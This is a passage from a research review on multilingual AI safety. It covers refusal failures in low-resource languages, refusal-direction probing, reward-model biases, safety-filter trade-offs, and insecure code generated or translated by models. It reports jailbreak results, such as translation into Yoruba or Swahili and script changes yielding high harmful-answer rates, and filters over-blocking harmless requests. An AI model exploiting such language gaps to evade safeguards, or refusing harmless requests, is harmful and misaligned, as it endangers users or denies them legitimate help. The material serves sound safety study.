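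*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested a way to repair refusal without examples in the target languages. It applied a refusal signal from English to Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and reports better refusals with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. The method helped little where a model was already fairly safe and was counterproductive where a model was very unsafe, so it may help least in the languages where refusal is weakest.

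### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless requests in the study by Aziz and colleagues were ordinary instructions that bore little resemblance to the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two sets by topic or wording without detecting harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with XSTest, a public collection that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. They trained a classifier on Qwen's English activations and applied it to nine other languages. The table gives the AUC for English and four of those languages.

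| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Similar-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The result for Amharic is close to guessing. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed nearly the same pattern. Translation quality does not seem to be the main cause of the drop, because Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation scores but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. How a model splits text into tokens may matter more. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word and about one in Mandarin. But Hindi is split about as finely as Amharic, and its AUC fell much less. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of training data. They also call the harmful requests safe at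 one point in the paper, so the result needs replication.

If it holds, models recognise harm less well in low-resource languages than Aziz and colleagues suggest. Their repair still raised refusals in practice, but the share of harmless requests refused, 12.7%, would probably be higher if those requests resembled harmful ones.

*Minionese* makes the comparison harder in another way, by rewriting each of 385 harmful requests as a harmless one with the same structure and about the same length. For example, a letter inciting violence became a letter encouraging peace. The researchers translated the pairs into 17 other languages and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages and over 70% in the two lowest of the benchmark's four resource groups, including 100% in Yoruba. Aya answered fewer in most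 languages, but 95% in Swahili.

Another of the benchmark's attacks, changing the script, had opposite effects in different languages. In Korean it made Llama and Aya answer 98% to 99% of harmful requests, while in Yoruba two of the three models answered almost none. Across all attack types, the models mostly refused in 75% to 88% of language-attack combinations for languages in the second-highest resource group, but in only 31% to 50% for those in the third-highest.

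In the upper three groups, a classifier could detect harmful requests from the activations with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models usually answered them. *Minionese* attributes these failures to a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal, much as in the threshold example. In the lowest group the signal faded, and for Yoruba and Zulu the AUC approached 0.5 in the later layers. Recalibration would not help much there, because no threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests when their scores overlap almost completely.

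Some of these failures may come from poor comprehension. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could identify the aim of a translated request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. When they understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English. *Minionese* counts every readable answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model has misunderstood the question, so its 100% attack success rate for Yoruba is weak evidence of how much help an attacker would get.

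*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides the best evidence that a larger model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages, and paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with a *cosine similarity* of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular). The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Yet strengthening the harmfulness direction throughout the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had wrongly answered, and affected only 4% of harmless ones. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount made it refuse about 13%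 of those harmful requests.

Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The subnetworks most associated with harmful requests overlapped considerably across languages in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last one. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this pattern may explain why refusal fails in one language and works in another. They tested languages the model was built to handle, so the result does not show that models recognise harm in languages they barely know.

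### Whether languages share one direction

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, by Wang and colleagues, gives the most optimistic account. It argues that refusal directions transfer between languages because they are roughly parallel. Strengthening a direction taken from English, German or Thai brought harmful answers close to zero in most of the 14 languages, but in Yoruba the English direction only reduced Gemma's harmful answers from 58% to 28%.

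Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Let r_en be the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in English, and r_ℓ the same difference in language ℓ. They measure how much of the English signal is retained as

100 · (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

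The result depends on the angle between the two differences and their relative lengths. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 59% as long as the English one, so the model retained 27% of the signal. This was the highest of the 12 combinations of language and model in the main results. The other 11 were all below 10%, and six were slightly negative.

Each request had a literal translation and a version that native speakers had adapted to local culture. The two versions had very similar activations and both retained little of the English signal, so unfamiliar cultural references do not seem to be the main cause of the failure. Oppong and colleagues did not test the effect of strengthening the signal. The models often repeated themselves, changed language or produced corrupted text, especially in Amharic, so poor language ability may explain part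 of the missing signal.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wang and colleagues mostly tested languages with far more text available. Ivanova found both patterns in one model. Strengthening the English direction reduced harmful answers from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Bashkir's direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer she used, but the two aligned better in later layers. Measuring every language at the same layer can therefore make a signal look weaker than it is.

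Wang and colleagues also disagree with Aziz and colleagues about why refusals fail, partly because they measure separation differently. Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They use the *silhouette score*, which compares requests' distance from others of their own kind with their distance from the other kind, across all dimensions. This score can be low even when one direction separates the two kinds almost perfectly. Suppose two requests of the same kind are typically 10 units apart and two of different kinds are 10.5 units apart. The silhouette score is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 0.05, which looks like almost no separation. But if the whole difference between the kinds lies along one direction, their averages are √(10.5² − 10²) ≈ 3.2 units apart on it. With a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, the AUC is 0.99.

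The silhouette score also predicts refusals poorly in Wang and colleagues' results. In Llama, the score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The conflict between the findings of Aziz and colleagues and those of Oppong and colleagues is harder to explain. Oppong and colleagues found a negative retained signal for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen, where Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful from harmless requests well above chance. A negative signal means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Both teams looked at almost the same layer of Qwen, so depth is probably not the reason. The difference may come from their choice of requests, since Balani and Panda showed how much the AUC depends on it. Running both measurements on the same requests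 would help to resolve the conflict.

### Limits of the method

A classifier may detect harm from a model's activations even if the model does not use that information. Strengthening a direction in the activations is a better test of whether the model uses it, but this can push activations into a range that no real request produces. Both methods also rely on linear patterns. If a model represents harm in Yoruba in a more complicated way, a linear classifier could miss it, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model does not recognise the harm at all.

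Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, several of them released in 2024. Larger models may represent low-resource languages better, but the results from 30-billion-parameter models cover only fairly well-supported languages. Such tests require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed systems. Only Anthropic could therefore use them to find out why Claude Opus 4.8 gave more harmful answers in English than in Yoruba in *TukaBench*.

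## Experiments on training data, reward models and safety filters

The most direct way to find out why a model fails in Swahili would be to train two copies on different data and compare them. Few studies make such a clean comparison. Those that come closest suggest that multilingual training data improves reward models and safety filters outside English, although the gains don't reliably extend to languages missing from the data. They also suggest that the standard test of a reward model can miss much of the problem.

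### Accuracy on pairs of answers

That test uses a request *x* with two answers, one that people judged better and one they judged worse. A reward model gets the pair right if

r(x, better) > r(x, worse),

where r is its score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

To build *M-RewardBench*, a benchmark of 23 languages, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) took about 2,870 such pairs from RewardBench, an English test, and translated them with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed pairs with several errors or with ideas that made sense only in English. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the reward models. The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, to pick the better answer, while the other three calculate a score for each answer.

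| Reward model | French | Arabic | Hindi | Farsi | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.2 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 74.4 | 70.4 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 72.2 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

Prompted models like GPT-4 Turbo scored 3% lower on average than they did in English, and the other kinds of reward model scored more than 8% lower. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on safety pairs and about 2 points on reasoning pairs.

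The correct answers in this test are still the English ones. When Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers, Spanish speakers agreed with the original label only 80% of the time. In most disagreements, the annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as mistakes, conferred with the annotators and updated the labels, which raised agreement to 98%. This is sensible if the aim is to test whether English safety preferences carry over, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of what Spanish speakers want.

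The gap has since become much smaller. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) tested three strong models whose scores fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points from English to the 23 languages. However, *Lost in Translation* (2026), which extends the same set of languages to models that judge images, notes that none of the 23 counts as low-resource. The small gap is therefore little evidence about how models perform in low-resource languages such as Swahili.

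Anugraha and colleagues also come fairly close to a controlled comparison of training data. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models as judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with judges trained from the same models on English examples only. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Test | No judge training | English data | 72 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | English | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
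| Qwen3-4B | 23 languages | 84.5 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 languages | 86.6 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | English | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 languages | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |

The English-only judges were trained on at most 14,000 examples, so for the two smaller models the advantage of the multilingual data may come mostly from there being more of it. The results for the 14-billion-parameter model are more informative, because English data improved its performance in English but made it slightly worse across the 23 languages, while multilingual data improved it on both tests.

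A reward model that scores higher on preference pairs doesn't necessarily give better training results, though. Anugraha and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model once with each of two reward models, then counted how often an LLM judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4.1-mini. Their own reward model scored slightly higher on M-RewardBench than Nvidia's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B (89.2% against 89.0%). But across 23 languages it raised the win rate from 39.1% to 45.2%, while Nemotron raised it to 47.0%. In English, their reward model did slightly better than Nemotron, raising the win rate from 49.1% to 57.3%, so the gap between English and the overall average grew from 10 points to 12.

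### Scores that shift with the language

Suppose a reward model scores the better of two answers +3 and the worse one −3 in English, but scores the same answers +7 and +1 in Hindi. It ranks them correctly in both languages. But if a developer blocks every answer that scores below 0, the worse answer is blocked in English but passes in Hindi. Adding a constant to every score in one language doesn't change which answer in a pair scores higher, so a developer who measures only accuracy on pairs cannot detect the shift.

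*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight judges and reward models tested on M-RewardBench scored the same answers differently depending on the language. Scores were higher in languages with less text on the web, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. Prompted judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a scale from 1 to 5. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81.

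The effect on decisions can be large. With one threshold for all languages, the safety split gave this result for a reward model called Skywork-LLaMA-8B:

| Language | Accuracy on pairs | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

If the threshold was applied to both answers in every pair, half of the answers tested were the better ones. Accepting 23% of the English answers then means blocking at least 54% of the better ones, and accepting 67% of the Ukrainian answers means letting through at least 34% of the worse ones. English speakers would therefore see more needless blocking, and Ukrainian speakers would see more harmful text.

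Zhou and colleagues say professional translators produced the translations, whereas Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate and human checks. Odd phrasing might therefore explain part of the shift, but it can't easily explain all of it, since the French and Italian texts are translations too and scored low. The researchers attribute the shift to uncertainty. Languages whose text was less predictable to the underlying model got higher scores on average. Within a single language, however, less predictable answers did not consistently score higher, and in chat they mostly scored lower. Scores still depended on the language after the researchers controlled for predictability.

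In training, developers usually compare several answers to one request in one language, so a constant shift cancels out, as it does in the accuracy test. The shift matters more if the model can choose its language, because it might then earn a higher reward by switching. It matters most for filters with a fixed threshold. Correcting each language by its own constant cut the differences in acceptance rates between languages by 61% on average, but the system must know the language to do this. When the researchers mixed English and Hindi in one text, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English, and the share accepted under the English threshold rose from 50% to 75%.

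Forced-choice tests also can't record ties, although people often think two answers are equally good. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let annotators declare a tie when they compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On safety, 94.6% of the human verdicts were ties. In Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed with the annotators on safety only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner. A model trained on these models' verdicts would learn safety differences that Yoruba speakers didn't see.

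A majority vote of the five best of twelve judges did no better than the best single judge. Those five agreed with each other more than with people, and when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same pair 69% of the time. Agreement with people was highest in Hindi, but Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing this to the language, since the subsets differ in size and partly in the tasks and models that supplied the answers. Only one annotator labelled each pair before review, so some of the disagreement between judges and people may be ordinary variation among annotators.

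### Whose preferences the ratings record

Many reward models assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit for the difference in reward is r_A − r_B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Training against this reward pushes the model towards A for everyone. If the raters all live in one country and the model is then used in another where only 20% prefer A, four in five users there get the answer they like less, and more ratings from the first country would not fix this.

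It is harder to establish how much real populations differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the answers. All of them wrote in English, so the data can help separate the effect of a rater's country from that of the rater's language. Before the conversations, participants rated how much different qualities matter in a model. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed more about the importance of a model's alignment with their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These differences between individuals need not follow national borders, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans White, Western and educated.

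The larger *Community Alignment* project at Meta used nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed participants everyday requests in local languages, each with a default model answer and three that the researchers had curated to express different values. They focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey, secular versus traditional values and self-expression versus economic or physical security. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. Differences within countries were therefore large, and a sample of American raters would already contain much of the disagreement.

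The models varied much less. When 21 of them answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security values. An LLM judge classified these answers, with an accuracy of 80% to 91% on examples with known labels.

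This uniformity limits what any group of raters can teach a model. When researchers sample four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contain a traditional answer and 30% a security-minded one, so a rater who wants either kind usually has none to choose.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by changing only how the candidate answers were produced. They took requests from PRISM and tried to steer models towards each kind of value with four standard methods. The methods worked poorly with ordinary samples, even when the answers came from 21 different models. All of them improved substantially when a single model wrote all four candidate answers to a request together and was told to represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. So recruiting raters in more countries probably won't help much unless developers also change what the raters see. The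 experiment covered values in everyday chat and included no low-resource language among its five, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of refusals in Swahili.

### Adding safety training outside English

Safety training in a new language might fail because there is too little of it, or because the model learned the language too poorly in pretraining. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' *The Language Barrier* (2024) for the second explanation, which links multilingual safety failures to uneven language coverage in pretraining. If that is right, each safety example improves the model less in the languages where safety training is most needed.

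Some of the strongest results in the review come from fairly easy languages. One project combined two training methods and cut toxic output by 99% in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, where a model with good English has a head start. Hindi has more text than most languages, and another project found that 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. This suggests that quality limits these datasets more than quantity does.

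Safety training on bad data can make a model less safe. In one experiment, researchers trained open multilingual models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks then succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often, apparently because some of the refusals were too ambiguous for the smaller models to learn from. Filtering out those examples reduced the damage. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when the examples are harmless. A team that adapts a model to Hausa, for example, therefore needs to repeat its safety tests afterwards, including the English ones.

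Because native-language ratings are scarce, several methods rely on English instead. Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) measures how much more strongly a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one. If this gap is 4 in English and 1 in Swahili, training pushes the Swahili gap towards 4. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, MPO consistently beat two standard training methods on multilingual safety tests, even with noisy data. A related method aligns the model's internal representations of different languages and needs no example answers in the new languages. A third edits the small set of weights that seems to be responsible for safety behaviour, and it reduced the success of attacks in low-resource languages with almost no loss in general reasoning.

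All of these treat English as the standard to match, which made sense for the models of 2023 but makes less sense for a model such as Claude Opus 4.8. In *TukaBench*, it gave harmful answers about twice as often in English as in Yoruba, so matching its English behaviour could make harmful answers in Yoruba more common.

### Misses and false alarms in safety filters

A filter can fail by missing harmful text or by blocking harmless text. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score,

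F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful texts the filter catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Two very different filters can have the same F1. On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, suppose filter A catches 95 harmful ones with 15 false alarms, and filter B catches 85 with 2. Both score about 0.91. Now suppose a million real requests come in, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A catches 100 more of them than B does, but blocks about 150,000 harmless requests compared with B's 20,000. For the bank's Swahili-speaking customers, that difference decides whether the assistant is usable.

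Most of the published gains are hard to interpret in these terms. SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages trained on 266,000 local and translated prompts, improved the "defence success rate" by 48% over Meta's LlamaGuard. This kind of rate normally measures the share of attacks stopped, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. MrGuard, which writes out its reasoning before it decides, improved average F1 by more than 15% across eight languages. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports both gains and also describes PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark for multilingual filters that combines real multilingual conversations with human-verified translations.

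Anugraha and colleagues compare training data more directly. Their training set included multilingual safety examples from the PolyGuard project, and they evaluated the judges on a separate toxicity test in 27 languages. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Starting model | No judge training | English data | 72 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.1 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
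| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 79.4 | 90.2 |

For the two smaller models, English data alone produced most of the improvement. The largest model gained almost nothing from English data, but it was also trained on the fewest English examples. An older model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 91.3 without any of this training and 90.4 with it. Multilingual data is evidently one way to make a good filter, but some models don't need it.

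The source of training data may matter as much as the number of languages it covers. The CultureGuard filter beat filters trained on translated English. A language model adapted its 386,000 training examples to local cultures, and native speakers validated them. Naively translated training data made LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, perform worse.

A product with a weak model and a product with a weak filter can give users harmful answers at the same rate. Let h be the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully with the filter off, and m the share of those answers that the filter misses. Users then see harmful answers to a share h · m of harmful requests. This share is 2% for a model with h = 40% behind a filter with m = 5%, and also for a model with h = 4% behind a filter with m = 50%. The first product needs better refusals, and the second needs a better filter. If the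 filter breaks, or somebody runs the model without it, the share rises to 40% for the first product and 4% for the second.

The filter's miss rate, m, depends on the harmful answers the model actually gives. A standard set of harmful texts can give too low a figure, because a filter trained on data similar to the model's may be weak on the same cases. A filter that misses 5% of harmful texts in general could miss half of the model's harmful answers. Evaluators therefore need to collect the model's answers with the filter off and run the filter on those same answers. They also need to test the model and the filter separately on harmless requests, because a user whose request is refused can't tell which of the two was overcautious.

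### Working through English

A developer can also avoid training in each language by translating text into English. One study in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, filters that first translate text into English did better than filters that read the original. This is consistent with the LionGuard result, which concerned translated training data. A new filter trained on translations learns from unnatural examples, whereas translating the input lets the developer use a filter already well trained in English.

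However, translating text before filtering it can remove the harmful meaning. Another study found that harmful content combining several elements often changes meaning when translated, so filters miss it. A slur or a dangerous local remedy may be translated as something bland.

Anugraha and colleagues tested the use of English for reasoning rather than translation. They prepared the same training examples in three versions and kept only those where all three led to the right verdict, so that language was the main difference. Judges did best when both the instructions and the reasoning were in English, and nearly as well when only the instructions were in the user's language. Judges that reasoned in the user's language did worst, but they gained most from training and ended up better than untrained models reasoning in English. This fits Takase and Honda's finding that English solutions helped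 a model with Swahili maths.

One reason to accept slightly lower accuracy is that native speakers can check reasoning written in their own language. Several of the annotators preferred it. Annotators rated its factual quality at 2.78 out of 3 after training, up from 2.06 for the original model. A ministry that has to justify a blocked application might reasonably choose the version whose reasoning its staff can read.

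### Languages left out of training

CultureGuard also worked in some languages missing from its training data. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For each statement, the researchers wrote one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

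Google's Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, both had extra training for some of the low-resource languages. In those languages, their sycophancy rates were within a point of their rates in high-resource languages. In five languages nearly absent from ordinary instruction data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, both models were much more sycophantic. Sarvam-M's rate was 36 points higher than in high-resource languages, the largest gap among the six models tested.

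Shah and colleagues conclude that coverage in the training data matters more than model size. The pattern supports this, but the models also differ in design and tokenization, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than training one model with and without a language. A model that can't read Khmer should also choose between the two replies almost at random, which would raise a low sycophancy rate towards 50% without any change in its safety. Random choice wouldn't explain why some models passed 70% on dangerous topics, but they may have chosen one reply more often because it used more common words. For Qwen 2.5, the gap was almost the same on neutral topics (18 points) as on dangerous ones (20 points), so much of it may be a general loss of ability.

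## Security of generated code across programming languages

A program can do everything its user asked for and still let an attacker in. Suppose the bank asks a model for a function that takes a formula typed by a customer, such as 3 * (4 + 2), and returns the result. The function can *parse* the text, splitting it into numbers and operators and rejecting anything else, and then do the arithmetic. Or it can pass the text to the language's interpreter, which runs it as code. Both versions return 18, so both pass an ordinary test. But the interpreter will also run anything else a customer types, including a program that copies the bank's records.

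*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on tasks of this kind. In Python, the models usually parsed the text with a parser from the standard library. JavaScript's standard library has no such parser, and the models mostly ran the text directly. A programmer can write a small parser in JavaScript, but running the text takes one line.

The security ranking of the two languages reverses for tasks that use settings files. YAML is a common format for these files, and some programs that load it also run instructions hidden in the file. In the YAML tasks, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, and none of the JavaScript ones were. The JavaScript loader is safe by default. The Python task came with an unsafe loader already imported, and most answers used it. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models use the shortest option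 that the language or the prompt offers, whether or not it is safe.

The same shortcut can therefore cause an error in one language and run without one in another. Many websites identify a logged-in user by a signed token, and the program should accept only the intended signing algorithm. The Python library raises an error if the program does not specify an algorithm, and only 4% of the working Python programs were insecure. In Go and C, a program that accepts several algorithms still runs, and 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs were insecure.

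### What newer models fixed

The study used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that covers 31 types of security weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task gives the start of a source file and a comment that describes what the function should do without mentioning security. The models each wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total. One test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it with an input designed to trigger the weakness.

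The *functionality-security gap* is F − S, where F is the share of programs that work and S is the share that work and survive the attack. The vulnerability rate among working programs is (F − S) / F. If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 of those survive the attack, the gap is 20 percentage points and the vulnerability rate is 25%.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the gap for each family's largest models, with one attempt per task. Changes smaller than three points were not statistically significant.

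| Family | Oldest and newest model | Oldest to middle | Oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 |

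No model family closed the gap. Among the newest large models, it ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The families are hard to rank by progress because OpenAI's three models span 26 months, while MiniMax's span less than six.

In Google's result, the vulnerability rate among working programs fell from about 45% to 30%. The share of all programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares barely changed and understates the improvement. The vulnerability rate among working programs matters more to a developer who throws away programs that don't work.

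Newer models made the clearest progress on server-side request forgery, where every model family improved. In this attack, someone gets a server to contact an address it should not. On cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, OpenAI's large models brought the vulnerability rate to zero, while Qwen's stayed at the maximum. Almost every model remained insecure on two weaknesses that a program can avoid just by removing line breaks from a user's text before writing it to a log or a web header.

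Some newer models also left out protections that older ones had included. In one task, code from earlier Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models searched for a user's text literally. Code from the same companies' newest large models treated the text as a search pattern, so an attacker could tie up the server by submitting a pattern that takes very long to match. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst weaknesses. Smaller models were less secure than large ones from the same generation in eight of the nine comparisons that showed a significant difference.

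The benchmark tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so a single unusual task can determine the result. It is also older than most of the models, so their training data may include its tasks. That could make the improvements look larger than they are, but it would not explain the weaknesses that remain.

### Scarce training data or a hazardous language

C had the highest vulnerability rate of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models. It also had the highest rate when Santos de Moura and colleagues compared only the 15 weaknesses they could test in every language. C is old and very widely used, so a shortage of C code in the training data is unlikely to explain this.

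The memory errors C is known for, such as reading past the end of a list, don't explain its position either. The benchmark scores its dedicated memory tasks separately, and they had the lowest vulnerability rate for every model. The models did badly in C on tasks such as putting a user's text into a web page. In Python or Go, one standard function call makes the text harmless, but in C the model has to write that function itself. On the cross-site scripting task, every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote was insecure, while Google's small models had vulnerability rates close to zero in Go and Python.

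Scarcity may still contribute to the difficulty in C. Few people build web pages in C, so safe examples of that task could be rare even though C code is plentiful. The difficulty can change, since OpenAI's models improved more in C than in any other language.

*On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the effect of the amount of training data, although it covers repairing flawed code rather than writing new code. The models did best in Go and worst in C and C++, even though the training set had similar numbers of examples for Go (1,171), C (1,063) and C++ (959). C# had only 159 examples and still did not come last. These counts exclude pretraining, where the balance between languages may be very different. The main measure also required an exact match with the original repair, so it rejected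 correct repairs written differently.

*SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on AI and code security (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that Python dominates the benchmarks for writing code and that C and C++ dominate those for finding flaws. None of these languages is rare. The survey lists a translation benchmark that covers 19 niche languages but has no tests that run the code. Another project supplies training examples for seven low-resource programming languages. Neither the benchmark nor the project measures whether generated code is secure against attack.

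A ministry's records system might have its own scripting language, and a model's only source on it might be a manual in the prompt. If the generated code used a Python function name that the language lacks, it would probably cause an error that somebody notices, but code that wrongly assumed the loader is safe by default, as it might be in another language, might run without an error and be insecure. To measure how much scarce training text adds to this risk, researchers would have to compare languages with similar libraries but very different amounts of training text.

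### Translating programs between languages

Organisations often use models to translate old software into a newer language. The original code may already contain the right protections, which the translation may or may not preserve. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Code Crosses Borders*, collected 720 files, mostly from real projects with publicly recorded flaws. The flaw had been repaired in 480 of them and was still present in 240. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced 6,000 translations. Two security researchers judged each translation independently, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives average percentages.

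| Translation | Works correctly | Repaired file becomes insecure | Flawed file stays insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 63.1 | 42.6 | 69.3 |
| Java to Go | 60.1 | 38.5 | 65.7 |
| PHP to Python | 62.9 | 41.5 | 75.7 |
| PHP to Go | 62.0 | 37.6 | 72.7 |
| C or C++ to Rust | 70.5 | 18.2 | 54.5 |

Across all language pairs, the models made between 28.6% (Qwen2.5-Max) and 45.0% (GPT-4o mini) of the repaired files insecure when translating them. The paper's abstract gives this range for all the translations, but the range covers only the 4,200 translations of repaired files.

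About a third of the new flaws came from lost or altered checks on input, and another third from security functions that the model left out or replaced badly. For example, Java programs often use a *prepared statement*, which keeps a user's text separate from the database command. Some Python translations joined the two into one string instead. These translations work on ordinary input, but an attacker can type text that changes the command.

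Rust's compiler blocks most memory errors unless the programmer switches its checks off, and Chang and colleagues found no new flaws in translations that used only safe Rust. But all the C and C++ files concerned memory errors, while the Java and PHP files concerned other weaknesses, such as database and web attacks, so the lower rate for Rust reflects both the language and the kind of flaw. The judges read the programs rather than attacking them. Over a third of the translations did not work correctly, so some of the insecure ones would never have been used.

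Human review is a weak safeguard against security flaws in translated code. When 30 developers looked for flaws in eight samples, their average accuracy was 49.6%. Senior developers reached 67.2% but took more than twice as long as junior developers.

### Requests in languages other than English

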